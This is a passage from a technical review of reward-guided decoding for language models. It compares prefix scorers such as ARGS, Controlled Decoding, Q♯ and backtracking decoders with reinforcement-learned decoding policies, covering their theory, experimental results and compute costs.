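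Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a guide may be worthless. Reward models usually learn from pairs of finished responses, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two final scores. Suppose a trained model gives a finished response beginning with "Sure" a score of 4 and one beginning with "No" a score of 1. The loss does not determine how the model scores the two openings on their own. It could give "Sure" 0 and "No" 2, and ARGS would then favour the worse opening. It could also give every unfinished response 0, and ARGS would then leave the base model's choices unchanged until the last token.

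Mudgal and colleagues also use a reward that is zero until the last token. This does no harm because their decoder uses the scorer's predictions of the final reward, whereas ARGS uses the reward model's score for the unfinished prefix.

The proof shows only what the loss permits. Real reward models may still score many prefixes sensibly without any training on them, because a neural network applies the same weights to prefixes and finished responses. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut some pairs to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices 50%, 43% and 50% of the time at those lengths, respectively, and 80% of the time on complete summaries. These percentages are very uncertain because there were so few examples at each length, and people may also find it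 hard to tell which fragment is more promising.

*TreeBoN* (2024) avoids this second problem by comparing a reward model's scores for partial responses with its scores for the full ones. The two sets of scores had little correlation when the partial responses were a third of the full length, even when the cuts fell at natural breaks in meaning. That test used responses longer than 128 tokens, the limit in the ARGS experiments, so the method may work better on short responses.

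### Training the reward model on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose PARGS as a remedy. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and train the reward model to prefer the beginning of the better response, repeating this for different lengths. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects the probability that one prefix belongs to the preferred response. Like FUDGE, PARGS gives each prefix the label of the whole text, but here the label is a preference between two responses. The resulting prefix scorer learns from an existing set of responses, not from the base model's rollouts.

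They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with GPT-2 Large, on dialogue with Llama 2 7B and on general instructions with Zephyr 7B. The table gives average rewards from a separate model that scores finished responses.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding with FUDGE's targets | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
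| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS beat ARGS on all three tasks, although the difference on dialogue could easily be due to chance. In a translation test, ARGS lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) from 31.7 to 29.4, while a greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2. The uncertainty was also large, about 3.5 points either way.

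But ARGS also had a higher average reward than Controlled Decoding on all three tasks, by a large margin on summaries, which would be hard to explain if its prefix scores were arbitrary. The original ARGS experiment also suggests that these scores are informative. Khanov and colleagues measured success with the same reward model that had guided the decoding, so the gain is weak evidence of better responses but good evidence that the model's scores for prefixes helped to predict its scores for finished text. Reward models trained on finished text therefore seem to be unreliable but still useful for scoring prefixes. Training on prefixes is safer, although the results for Controlled Decoding show that it doesn't guarantee a better scorer.

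### Spreading one reward over many actions

A policy-gradient method does not need to score prefixes during generation, but it must determine during training which actions contributed to the reward. REINFORCE can separate the useful actions from the rest only by averaging over many responses.

Identifying which choices affect the reward can take many responses. Suppose a policy makes 500 choices per response, picking one of two options at random each time, and only one choice matters. Its better option raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80%. After 100 responses to the same prompt, that choice will typically show a 20-point difference in success between its two options, but about 15 of the 499 irrelevant choices will show a difference at least as large by chance. After 1,000 responses, almost none of them will. Ignoring tokens where the temperature hardly matters, as Su and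 colleagues did, removes many of the irrelevant choices.

Prefix scorers learn from equally noisy evidence, since all prefixes of a rollout are labeled with the same outcome. With too little data, a scorer makes wrong predictions and a policy learns to make poor decoding choices. These errors remain in deployment unless training continues.

### Critics that guide decoding

PPO reduces this noise with its value estimate, also called a critic. Developers usually discard the critic after training, but they can also use it for steering. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, did this with language models they had fine-tuned with PPO. Before choosing each token, their decoder searched a tree of possible continuations, using the critic to evaluate the unfinished text at each branch and exploring promising branches more. Compared with ordinary sampling from the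 same model, this raised the success rate by 34 percentage points when the task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, and by 26 points in the opposite direction. Generating 50 complete continuations and using the critic to pick one helped little or not at all. These gains may not carry over to a frozen base model, because the search steered a fine-tuned one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, trained only a critic and kept the language model frozen. GPT-2 wrote texts at a temperature of 2, to give the critic varied examples, and a reward model scored how well each finished text fitted a topic. The critic learned from temporal-difference errors, which compare its prediction at one token with its prediction at the next:

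$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(y^{t+1})-V(y^t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at that step, which is zero until the end, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Training minimizes the square of a weighted sum of the current and later errors. With no discount and equal weights on the errors, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final reward minus $V(y^t)$. Squaring this gives the CD-FUDGE loss, apart from a constant factor, so at this setting the reinforcement-learning method and the prefix scorer have the same training target.

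During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each of the ten most likely tokens by the ratio of the critic's value after adding that token to its current value. If the current value is 0.4, a token that raises it to 0.6 becomes 1.5 times as likely before rescaling, and one that lowers it to 0.2 becomes half as likely. Human raters judged this method's text more on topic than FUDGE's in 53% of comparisons and less so in 32%. The critic and the FUDGE classifier differed in their training data and reward as well as their learning algorithm, so the result doesn't show that temporal-difference learning caused the improvement.

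### Two separate distinctions

Bhardwaj and colleagues contrast a scorer trained offline with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but this combines two differences: whether the component predicts reward or chooses actions, and whether it learns from text the language model generates while the component is steering it.

| | Text from a fixed dataset or the unsteered model | Text from the current steered model |
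|---|---|---|
| **Predicts reward** | Controlled Decoding, critic-guided decoding | The retrained scorer in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* |
| **Chooses actions** | AutoDeco | The summarization policy, the GPT-2 adapter |

Critic-guided decoding is in the left column even though GPT-2 generated new texts throughout training. GPT-2 never changed, so a developer could have generated all the texts in advance. AutoDeco is also in that column because it learned from solutions sampled in advance.

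Bhardwaj and colleagues compare methods in the upper-left and lower-right cells of the table. If their policy did outperform Controlled Decoding, the cause could be its use of actions, its training on its own text, or both. Comparing it with a scorer that also trains on its own text would help isolate the effect of choosing actions. None of the methods in the table calls the reward function after training.

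## Which value to predict, and on whose text

A prefix scorer can steer badly even when the reward it was trained on is sound. It may predict the wrong quantity, it may have been trained on text unlike the text it later scores, or its small errors may build up over a long response. Researchers have found each of these faults in Controlled Decoding or in similar methods. Their remedies change the scorer's target, its training data or the decoder, but none replaces the scorer with a policy.

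### The best value for a whole response

Controlled Decoding scores a prefix by the average reward of the base model's completions. In use, however, the decoder keeps steering after the prefix, so a prefix that the base model usually continues badly may still lead to a high reward if the decoder can steer toward one of its good continuations.

To find the value that allows for this, apply the trade-off between reward and KL divergence to whole responses. The algebra for a single token carries over, with responses in place of tokens and final rewards in place of values. The best distribution over responses is therefore

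$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}.$$

A decoder needs this distribution one token at a time. The probability of writing $z$ next is the share of the weight that belongs to responses continuing with $z$, among all responses that begin with the current prefix. Adding up those weights gives

$$\pi^*(z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\big],$$

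where the expectation covers everything the base model might write after $z$. If we define

$$W(z)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\big],$$

the right-hand side becomes $\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,e^{\lambda W(z)}$. This is Controlled Decoding's rule with $W$ in place of $V$.

Both values average the reward over the ways the base model might finish the text. $V$ is the plain average, while $W$ is an exponential average that gives more weight to high rewards. They are equal if every continuation earns the same reward, and otherwise $W$ is larger. When the steering strength $\lambda$ is low, $W$ is approximately $V$ plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance of the reward. As $\lambda$ grows, $W$ approaches the highest reward that the base model has any chance of reaching.

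$W$ is also the optimal soft Q-function that Kim, Chang and colleagues used in their theory of adapters, the expected reward under the best steered model minus the cost of its further divergence. It may seem odd that rollouts from the unsteered model are enough to estimate it. They are enough because the best steered model is only a reweighting of the base model's own responses. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯* (pronounced "Q sharp"), built a prefix scorer on this formula, which they credit to earlier work. (They are a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who trained a temperature policy.)

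### A branch on which the averages disagree

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two branches. The left branch always pays 0.1. The right branch leads to a second choice, where the base model picks an ending worth 1 with a probability of 0.05 and an ending worth 0 otherwise. The plain averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so Controlled Decoding favours the left branch. At a steering strength of 4, the exponential average for the right branch is

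$$\tfrac14\ln\big(0.05\,e^{4}+0.95\big)=0.33,$$

which favours the right branch.

Suppose the base model takes each branch half the time. At the second choice, the reward is certain once the ending is chosen, so both decoders pick the good ending 74% of the time. They differ only at the first choice. The last column of the table gives the objective for whole responses, which is four times the expected reward minus the divergence.

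| Decoder | Goes left | Goes right | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Controlled Decoding (plain average) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Optimal policy (exponential average) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 0.95 |

Part of the difference in reward comes from the optimal policy moving further from the base model. Lowering its strength to about 3.35 makes its divergence match Controlled Decoding's and gives an expected reward of 0.41, only slightly better than Controlled Decoding's 0.39. The choice of average matters more when steering is strong. Controlled Decoding's expected reward peaks at about 0.47, near a strength of 6.5. At higher strengths, it falls toward 0.1 because the decoder settles on the left branch. The optimal policy's expected reward approaches 1 as strength increases.

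Zhou and colleagues also argue that, if the base model rarely goes left, Controlled Decoding at very high strength ends up further from the base model than the optimal policy. Their calculation counts only the divergence at the first choice, but the optimal policy also picks the good ending every time, which adds ln 20 (about 3 nats) to its total. The claim therefore holds only if the base model goes left less than about one time in 21.

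Controlled Decoding solves the problem that Mudgal and colleagues set, in which steering stops after the next token. Under that assumption, the left branch is better. They noted that this formulation is more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses, and that measuring divergence over whole responses, as they did in their experiments, favours PPO, DPO and IPO, which directly optimize the trade-off between reward and that divergence. However, readers receive whole responses and the decoder steers throughout them, so the exponential average is the better target for most uses.

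### Right-or-wrong rewards

The two values rank tokens in the same order when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that the base model reaches a correct answer after a given token. Controlled Decoding multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\lambda p}$, and the optimal rule multiplies it by $1+p(e^{\lambda}-1)$. Both factors grow with $p$, but at very different rates. The next table compares two candidate tokens at a strength of 10, which Zhou and colleagues used in most of their experiments. The last two columns show how much each rule raises the better token's odds against the worse one.

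| Chance of success after worse token | After better token | Plain average | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | × 1.09 | × 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | × 2.7 | × 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | × 148 | × 2.0 |

Controlled Decoding steers by the difference between the two chances, while the optimal rule, at this strength, steers by their ratio. On a very hard problem, Controlled Decoding therefore barely favors a token that makes success ten times as likely. On an easy problem, it nearly rules out a token from which the base model would still succeed half the time, which adds a lot of divergence for little gain.

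As the steering strength increases, the optimal rule approaches FUDGE's, which multiplies each token's probability by $p$. That rule produces exactly the base model's distribution over successful responses. For rewards of this kind, FUDGE therefore has the right target in the limit of strong steering, and the later Controlled Decoding departs from it by using a plain average.

For these rewards, the Q♯ scorer estimates $p$, as a Controlled Decoding scorer does, but the decoder converts $p$ to a weight differently. For other rewards, the Q♯ scorer predicts a distribution over the final reward, such as the probability that it falls in each of several ranges. The developer can then calculate $W$ for any steering strength without retraining the scorer.

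### Text written under steering

Even with the right target, a scorer may perform poorly on prefixes unlike those it learned from. Suppose a base model checks its arithmetic in one solution out of a hundred, and checking usually helps. A scorer that has learned this will steer the model toward checking. This creates a distribution shift, because most of the prefixes it then scores contain a check, although very few of its training examples did.

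A low average error on the base model's text therefore guarantees little. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove this with an extreme example in which each response is a string of 40 zeros and ones. A response is worth something only if it begins with 20 zeros, and one particular ending is then worth about a million times as much as any other. The scorer scores the first half perfectly but gives all endings the same score. Its average error on the base model's text is about one part in a million, because only about one in a million random responses begins with 20 zeros. The steered model always begins with 20 zeros, but it produces the valuable ending only about once in a million attempts, while the ideal distribution gives that ending about half the probability.

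Q♯ addresses this by collecting prefixes that the steered model writes. For each training response, it picks a switching point at random. If the point is token 80, the current steered model writes the first 79 tokens and the base model writes the rest. The final reward becomes the label for the prefixes from the switching point onward. The base model has to finish the text because $W$ is defined by the base model's continuations. The target therefore stays fixed while the prefixes change from round to round. The approach comes from imitation learning, where a learner gathers examples from situations that its own mistakes lead to.

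In the mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues ran two rounds. In the first, the base model alone wrote 16 solutions to each problem. In the second, they used the resulting scorer to collect more data, then trained a fresh scorer on the old and new data combined. They also prove that the method converges to the optimal policy with enough data, provided that the scorer's network can represent the true distribution of rewards.

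In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu and colleagues built a simpler loop called Iterative Value Refinement. They first train the scorer as in CD-FUDGE, on four of the base model's responses to each prompt. The steered model then generates the next set of responses from beginning to end, and they train the scorer on those.

Changing which model finishes the text also changes the value the scorer learns to predict. In the second round, the scorer learns the average reward under the first round's steered model. This is closer to what happens in use than the base model's average, but it omits the penalty for further divergence from the base model. In the branching example at a strength of 4, the right branch would have a value of 0.74 instead of the correct value under the objective, 0.33. The decoder would take the right branch 93% of the time and get an average reward of 0.70, but it would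 diverge so far from the base model that the objective would be 0.80, no better than with the base model's average.

### How much the changes help

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with Controlled Decoding on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH. They used 1-billion-parameter scorers to steer two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the KL divergence from the base model.

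| Base model and task | Base model | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ solved more problems in every row, but by no more than 2.2 percentage points. With 500 problems, chance alone typically moves a score of 45% by about two points. The difference in divergence is much clearer, with Q♯'s between a third and a half of Controlled Decoding's. This would be expected if the plain average makes Controlled Decoding push hard where there is little to gain. On validation problems from GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues also found that Controlled Decoding's divergence rose steeply with the steering strength, and that its accuracy eventually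 fell below the base model's. Q♯ was less sensitive to the steering strength.

The scorer also helped much larger models. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on MATH rose from 60.6% to 63.1% with a 1-billion-parameter scorer and to 64.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. With Llama 3 70B, the gains were about one point or less, and majority votes over eight answers became slightly less accurate.

Q♯ differs from Controlled Decoding in its target, loss function and training text, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them. An ablation on validation problems partly separates these effects. Training with squared error instead of the loss suited to right-or-wrong answers lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. Adding the second round of data raised it by 1.2 and 1.1 points, but also gave the scorer more text to train on. Zhou and colleagues do not report a scorer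 trained on the same amount of text from the base model alone, so some of this gain may come from the amount of text rather than its source.

The experiments with Iterative Value Refinement separate the two effects a little better. In dialogue, Liu and colleagues found that using five responses per prompt instead of four improved the scorer only slightly. With four responses, a second round on steered text raised the average reward in a blockwise search from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it to 3.15. A FUDGE-style scorer reached about 2.7. More text from the base model would probably not have produced the same improvement, so the change of text seems to have mattered in dialogue.

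For summaries, most of the gain came from sampling several responses. The FUDGE-style scorer reached a reward of 4.05, one round with four responses per prompt reached 4.25, and the second round added only 0.05. When Liu and colleagues steered token by token instead, the full method reached about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, while all the other methods stayed below 3.2 and got worse once the divergence passed 0.4. This decline fits distribution shift, since stronger steering takes the output further from the text those scorers were trained on.

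However, text from the model being steered is not always the best training material. Liu and colleagues trained one scorer for a safety-trained Llama 3 model and another for a version with its refusals removed, then used each scorer with both models. On 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the safety-trained model responded safely 92.9% of the time by itself, 96.1% with its own scorer and 97.5% with the other model's, though the last difference amounts to about three responses. The unrestricted model rose from 65.3% to 86.2% with its own scorer and to 81.0% with the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted model's scorer did better with both models because that model's responses were more varied. A scorer needs examples of bad continuations in its training data, and a model that rarely produces them supplies few.

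### A shortcut that fine-tuning did not correct

Zhou and colleagues also compared scorers with reinforcement learning on an artificial planning task that uses star graphs, in which several paths lead outward from a central node. The model receives a list of the connections and has to write the path from the centre to a given goal. The hard part is choosing the first node after the centre, because the path never branches from there. Models trained on correct paths learn the shortcut of picking this node at random and following its path to the end. With five paths, this succeeds 20% of the time.

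Scorers for Q♯ and Controlled Decoding were trained to steer GPT-2 models that had learned the shortcut, and other copies of the models were fine-tuned with REINFORCE and two preference methods, DPO and RPO. Both scorers brought accuracy close to 100%. REINFORCE and RPO did no better than guessing the first node. DPO often lowered the probability of both correct and incorrect paths until accuracy reached zero.

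The test does not help choose between the two averages. Once the model has written the first node, it nearly always completes that path, so the outcome is almost certain and the two values are nearly equal.

The comparison between scorers and reinforcement learning was also uneven. The scorers learned from pairs of correct and wrong paths, while REINFORCE learned only from the model's own attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one. This difference can't fully explain the result, because RPO also learned from such pairs and still failed. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a transformer has difficulty unlearning the shortcut once it has learned it. A scorer avoids this difficulty by overriding the base model's choice from outside. A token-reweighting policy trained by reinforcement learning would have the same advantage, but they did not test one, so the result is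 evidence against fine-tuning on this task but not against learned decoding policies.

### Small errors over a long response

A scorer with the right target and suitable training text can still make small errors, which can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with a base model that writes *a*, *b* and *c* at random, each a third of the time, and a reward of 1 for any response without a *c*. The ideal steered model never writes *c* and writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10% and makes no other mistakes, the steered model writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

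This bias is hard to notice in a single letter. Over 100 letters, it produces about 52 *a*'s instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,240 instead of 5,000, which almost never happens under the ideal distribution. The total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, rises from 0.02 for one letter to about 0.19 for 100, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that an error of $\varepsilon$ in this example produces a distance of at least order $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ for a response of $H$ tokens, until the distance nears its maximum.

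However, all of these responses avoid *c*, so the steered model earns the full reward at every length. The only error is in how often it produces each response, which is a serious fault if the user wants varied samples in the right proportions but a minor one if they want a single correct answer.

In a second example, the scorer's error does reduce the reward. The base model writes zeros and ones at random, and the reward is the proportion of ones. The scorer is accurate but one token late, so it ignores the last symbol of each prefix. Its ratings are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it rates both candidates for the next token the same, so it gives no guidance. The steered model writes ones half the time, compared with 73% of the time for the optimal policy. Such delays could easily occur in practice, since a sentence or a line of code is often easier to judge once it is complete.

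Later work supports the concern about length. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a guarantee for ordinary token-by-token steering in terms of the Bellman error, the mismatch between a scorer's rating of a prefix and its average rating one token later. The guarantee is useful only if that error is below $1/(2T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. For 500 tokens, the limit is 0.001, which a learned scorer is unlikely to meet everywhere. Steering may still work above the limit, and Controlled Decoding does raise rewards in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

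### Correcting errors by backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a decoder called VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which can add a token or remove the last one at each step. It picks a move at random, in proportion to the moves' weights. The weight for adding token $z$ is the base model's probability for $z$ times the estimated value of the prefix with $z$ attached. The weight for removing the last token is the estimated value of the current prefix. The values are the exponential kind, $e^{\lambda W}$, or the probability of success for a right-or-wrong reward.

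If the scorer were perfect, the current prefix's value would equal the total weight of all its continuations, and the decoder would delete a token half the time. With the biased scorer from the three-letter example, the decoder deletes a final *a* 51.2% of the time and a final *b* 48.8% of the time. The scorer's error makes the decoder too likely to add *a*, but also more likely to delete it. The method generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to draw samples using approximate counts.

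Backtracking cancels the scorer's errors completely if the decoder knows the true reward of a finished response and the scorer's errors on unfinished text stay within some fixed factor. The distribution of finished responses then approaches the ideal one, and a worse scorer only slows the process. Knowing the true reward means using the reward function after training, which is realistic for a rule such as avoiding a letter, but not for a mathematics problem whose answer nobody knows yet. For decoders that lack the true reward, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that most responses in the ideal distribution do not become drastically less likely than they should be. This guarantee requires the scorer to be accurate on average for text from the ideal distribution, not the base model's, so backtracking still requires suitable training text.

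Going back and forth makes the number of steps grow roughly with the square of the response's length, so a 500-token response could take on the order of 250,000 steps instead of 500. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped as soon as the decoder completed a response, which is faster but gives up the exact guarantee.

They tested VGB on short texts:

- On the three-letter task, with trained scorers and lengths of 5 to 10, its output was closer to the ideal distribution than ordinary steering's, and the advantage grew with length.
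- On an artificial task in which mistakes became visible one token late, it found correct responses faster than ordinary steering once the scorers were partly trained, even in elapsed time.
- When a small model had to complete sequences of brackets, it offered a better combination of accuracy and variety than blockwise methods with any of the settings tried.
- When a model with half a billion parameters wrote tests for a Python function, it matched the expected distribution of test lengths more closely (an error of 70, against 92) but did no better on the types of object in the tests.
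- It also wrote more coherent 32-token sentences without the letter "e", according to GPT-4o-mini.

None of this shows how the method would do on a reply of several hundred tokens with a learned reward.

Sequential Monte Carlo is an alternative that extends many partial responses in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves that it can essentially match VGB's guarantee. Some distortion can remain, though, when the number of partial responses is limited. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB to continuous data, such as the data diffusion models generate. In its tests, larger scorer errors slowed the backtracking method but left its final distribution about as accurate, while sequential Monte Carlo with a finite set of candidates stayed distorted.

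### What a policy avoids by training on its own text

Training a policy on final rewards doesn't require choosing between the two averages. In the branching example, suppose a token-reweighting policy starts from the base model's probabilities and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. At first, the right branch has a lower expected reward than the left because the policy rarely picks the good ending, so the chance of going right falls from 50% to about 45%. Meanwhile, the policy is learning to pick the good ending. Once it does so more than 10% of the time, the right branch has the higher expected reward, and the chance of going right starts to rise.

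With few rollouts, the policy may never reach the good ending. If it samples 20 responses and ten go right, there is a 60% chance that none of those ten reaches it. The policy would then learn only that the left branch earns reward. A scorer trained on the same responses would have the same problem, since its estimate for the right branch would be zero under either average.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' sampler can do even less with what it learns here, because the two branches are equally likely at every temperature. At the second choice, the policy's highest temperature, 1.2, raises the chance of the good ending from 5% to about 8%. Its best expected reward is 0.09, compared with 0.39 for Controlled Decoding at a strength of 4. In this case, the wrong target reduces the reward much less than the restricted actions do. The same would be true of the star graph, where the base model has no preference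 among the first nodes for a temperature to sharpen.

Online training addresses distribution shift more directly, because the policy learns from prefixes that its own choices produce. This is an advantage over a scorer trained only on the base model's text, but Q♯ and Iterative Value Refinement give scorers much the same advantage. It also disappears if the conditions of training and use differ, as when Lu and colleagues trained their adapter with GPT-2 and then used it with GPT-3.

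Whether a policy also avoids the growth of errors depends on whether the errors lower the final reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a scorer's errors are not amplified if its ratings are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some other reward. A token-reweighting policy always meets this condition, because its output is the ideal distribution for some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. But it can still write *a* 52.4% of the time, and over a long response this bias would change the mixture as much as it does with a scorer. Training on the reward alone would not correct the bias, because every response without a *c* earns the same score. A KL penalty would correct it, but Bhardwaj and colleagues and Su and colleagues both left it out. If a policy instead lowered its final reward by writing too few ones, training would push it to write more.

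All of this applies to the prompts used in training. A policy trained on its own summaries of how-to articles still has no training on summaries of court judgments, and a prefix scorer has the same problem with unfamiliar prompts.

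## What precomputed supervision costs, and what replaces it

Precomputed supervision is a collection of scored texts that a developer gathers before training a prefix scorer. For Controlled Decoding, it could be 100,000 of the base model's responses, each stored with its reward. A policy trained by reinforcement learning needs no such collection, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, but training it requires generating and scoring new texts throughout.

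Whether a method needs human labels is separate from whether it uses precomputed supervision. People must compare some responses before a learned reward model can score any, whether its scores then go to a scorer or to a policy. Mudgal and colleagues trained their length scorer on stored scores but needed no human labels, because a program can count tokens. The summarization policy used no stored scores, but its reward required a human-written summary of every training article.

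### Gathering texts for a scorer

The base model generates CD-FUDGE's training responses without the scorer, so a developer can produce them in large batches on idle machines.

Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per GSM8K question, or roughly 100,000 solutions, and Q♯'s second round added as many again. They dropped every question whose 16 solutions were all correct or all wrong, so some of that generation was wasted.

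Even when the reward can be computed without labels or a reward model, the scorer still needs a lot of text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a scorer to predict how much of a response remains. With $n$ tokens left, the target is $-(1-\gamma^n)$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. At their setting of 0.997 for Qwen2.5 models, the target is −0.45 with 200 tokens left and −0.26 with 100 left. Counting tokens supplies every target, but the scorer's error on held-out text fell as they sampled more completions per prompt, and they used up to 16.

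CD-Q can avoid generation if suitable text already exists, such as a company's old support conversations. The base model still has to compute next-token probabilities at every position in that text, but this is much faster than generating it because the model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. A developer could store the probabilities in advance. For 36,000 responses of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, they would take up about 1.8 terabytes at two bytes each, while the text itself would fit in a few dozen megabytes.

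### Fresh rollouts at every update

A policy trained with PPO generates a batch of responses, learns from their rewards and then discards them. It can't keep learning from old responses for long, because they reflect choices it may no longer make. For example, a policy that now usually chooses a temperature of 0.3 learns little from summaries generated at 0.9.

Reweighting old responses by how likely they are under the new policy, relative to the old one, would correct for this in principle, but the weights soon become extreme. If each of 200 choices in a response has become 5% more likely, the response needs a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. PPO uses a separate ratio for each choice, which works only while the policy has changed little. The discarded responses could still be useful to a prefix scorer, since Q♯ keeps its first round of data when it collects the second.

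The GPU time that reinforcement learning takes can closely follow the amount of text generated. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) reports a run on 32 GPUs in which a training step took about 6.1 GPU-hours, plus 27.4 for every 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations spent generating rollouts. Doubling generation from 10¹⁸ operations would therefore lengthen a step from about 33.5 to 60.9 GPU-hours. Generation may not account for all of the increase, because longer rollouts also take longer to judge and learn from.

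Small policies can take little compute to train if their reward arrives quickly. *Learning to Draft* (2026) describes two policies for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The policies decide how much to draft and are rewarded for speed. On one A100 GPU, training took 2 to 3.5 hours for one policy and 5 to 7 for the other, depending on the language model. Even with three iterations, the total stayed below 30 GPU-hours. A policy rewarded for correct answers could easily take longer to train, because each reward would require a complete solution.

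### A budget for one reward and for five

Let $N$ be the number of stored responses, $P$ the number of rollouts a policy needs for one reward, and $R$ the number of rewards. Writing a response costs $g$ with the base model alone and $g'$ with the policy steering it. A reward call costs $c$. Training costs $s$ per response for a scorer and $u$ per rollout for a policy. The totals are

$$C_{\text{scorer}}=N\big(g+R(c+s)\big),\qquad C_{\text{policy}}=R\,P\,(g'+c+u).$$

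The base model's responses don't depend on the reward, so they can be generated once and reused to train a scorer for each reward. Training a policy requires new responses for each reward, because the responses come from the policy, which changes with the reward. For CD-Q on existing text, the compute needed to read a response replaces $g$.

The next table uses invented but plausible numbers. Every method uses 36,000 responses per reward, so each GPU-second per response adds 10 GPU-hours. The base model takes 1 second to write a response and 0.1 to read one, and a reward call takes 0.2. Training takes 0.6 seconds per response for a scorer or a token-reweighting policy, and 0.1 for a small settings policy. The token-reweighting policy also slows each rollout to 1.5 seconds. The last column gives the extra compute needed to repeat the work for a new base model.

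| Method | One reward | Five rewards | New base model, five rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE scorer | 18 | 50 | 50 |
| CD-Q scorer, existing text | 9 | 41 | 31 |
| Sampling-settings policy | 13 | 65 | 65 |
| Token-reweighting policy | 23 | 115 | 115 |

With one reward, the settings policy needs less compute than the CD-FUDGE scorer because its network takes so little to train. With five, the scorer needs less because all five rewards share the same responses. Its advantage grows if the developer also wants to try different mixtures of the five, because scorers for separate rewards can be added together at generation time. Twenty mixtures therefore need no more training than one, while 20 settings policies would take 260 GPU-hours.

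Bhardwaj and colleagues tried six versions of their reward on arXiv papers, and each version required its own training run with new summaries. With a scorer, they could have reused one set of summaries for all six versions and measured its overlap with the references only once.

Changing the base model removes much of this advantage, since CD-FUDGE then needs new responses. CD-Q can keep its stored scores because each score depends on the text, not on the model that wrote it. If the old component works well enough with the new model, as scorers and adapters sometimes do within a model family, it needs no retraining. The sampler of Bhardwaj and colleagues is less likely to transfer because it takes the base model's hidden states as input, and another model represents the same text with different hidden states.

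The assumption that every method needs 36,000 responses matters more than any of the other numbers. The policy is cheaper whenever

$$P<N\,\frac{g/R+c+s}{g'+c+u}.$$

With the same numbers, the settings policy costs less than the CD-FUDGE scorer for one reward if it needs fewer than about 50,000 rollouts. For five rewards the limit is about 28,000 rollouts each, and it never falls below about 22,000 however many rewards there are. Bhardwaj and colleagues used only 100 prompts per run, far below these limits, though their results showed mixed signs of learning. If reward calls are the main expense, for instance because a person rates every response, the method that needs fewer responses costs less. It is hard to say which method that would be without a study that trains both for the same model and reward.

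### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

After training, most of the computation is the work done for each token. A prefix scorer can take the prefix with one candidate token attached and return a single number, so scoring ten candidates takes ten calls. It can also take the prefix alone and return a number for every token in the vocabulary in one call, as a language model does.

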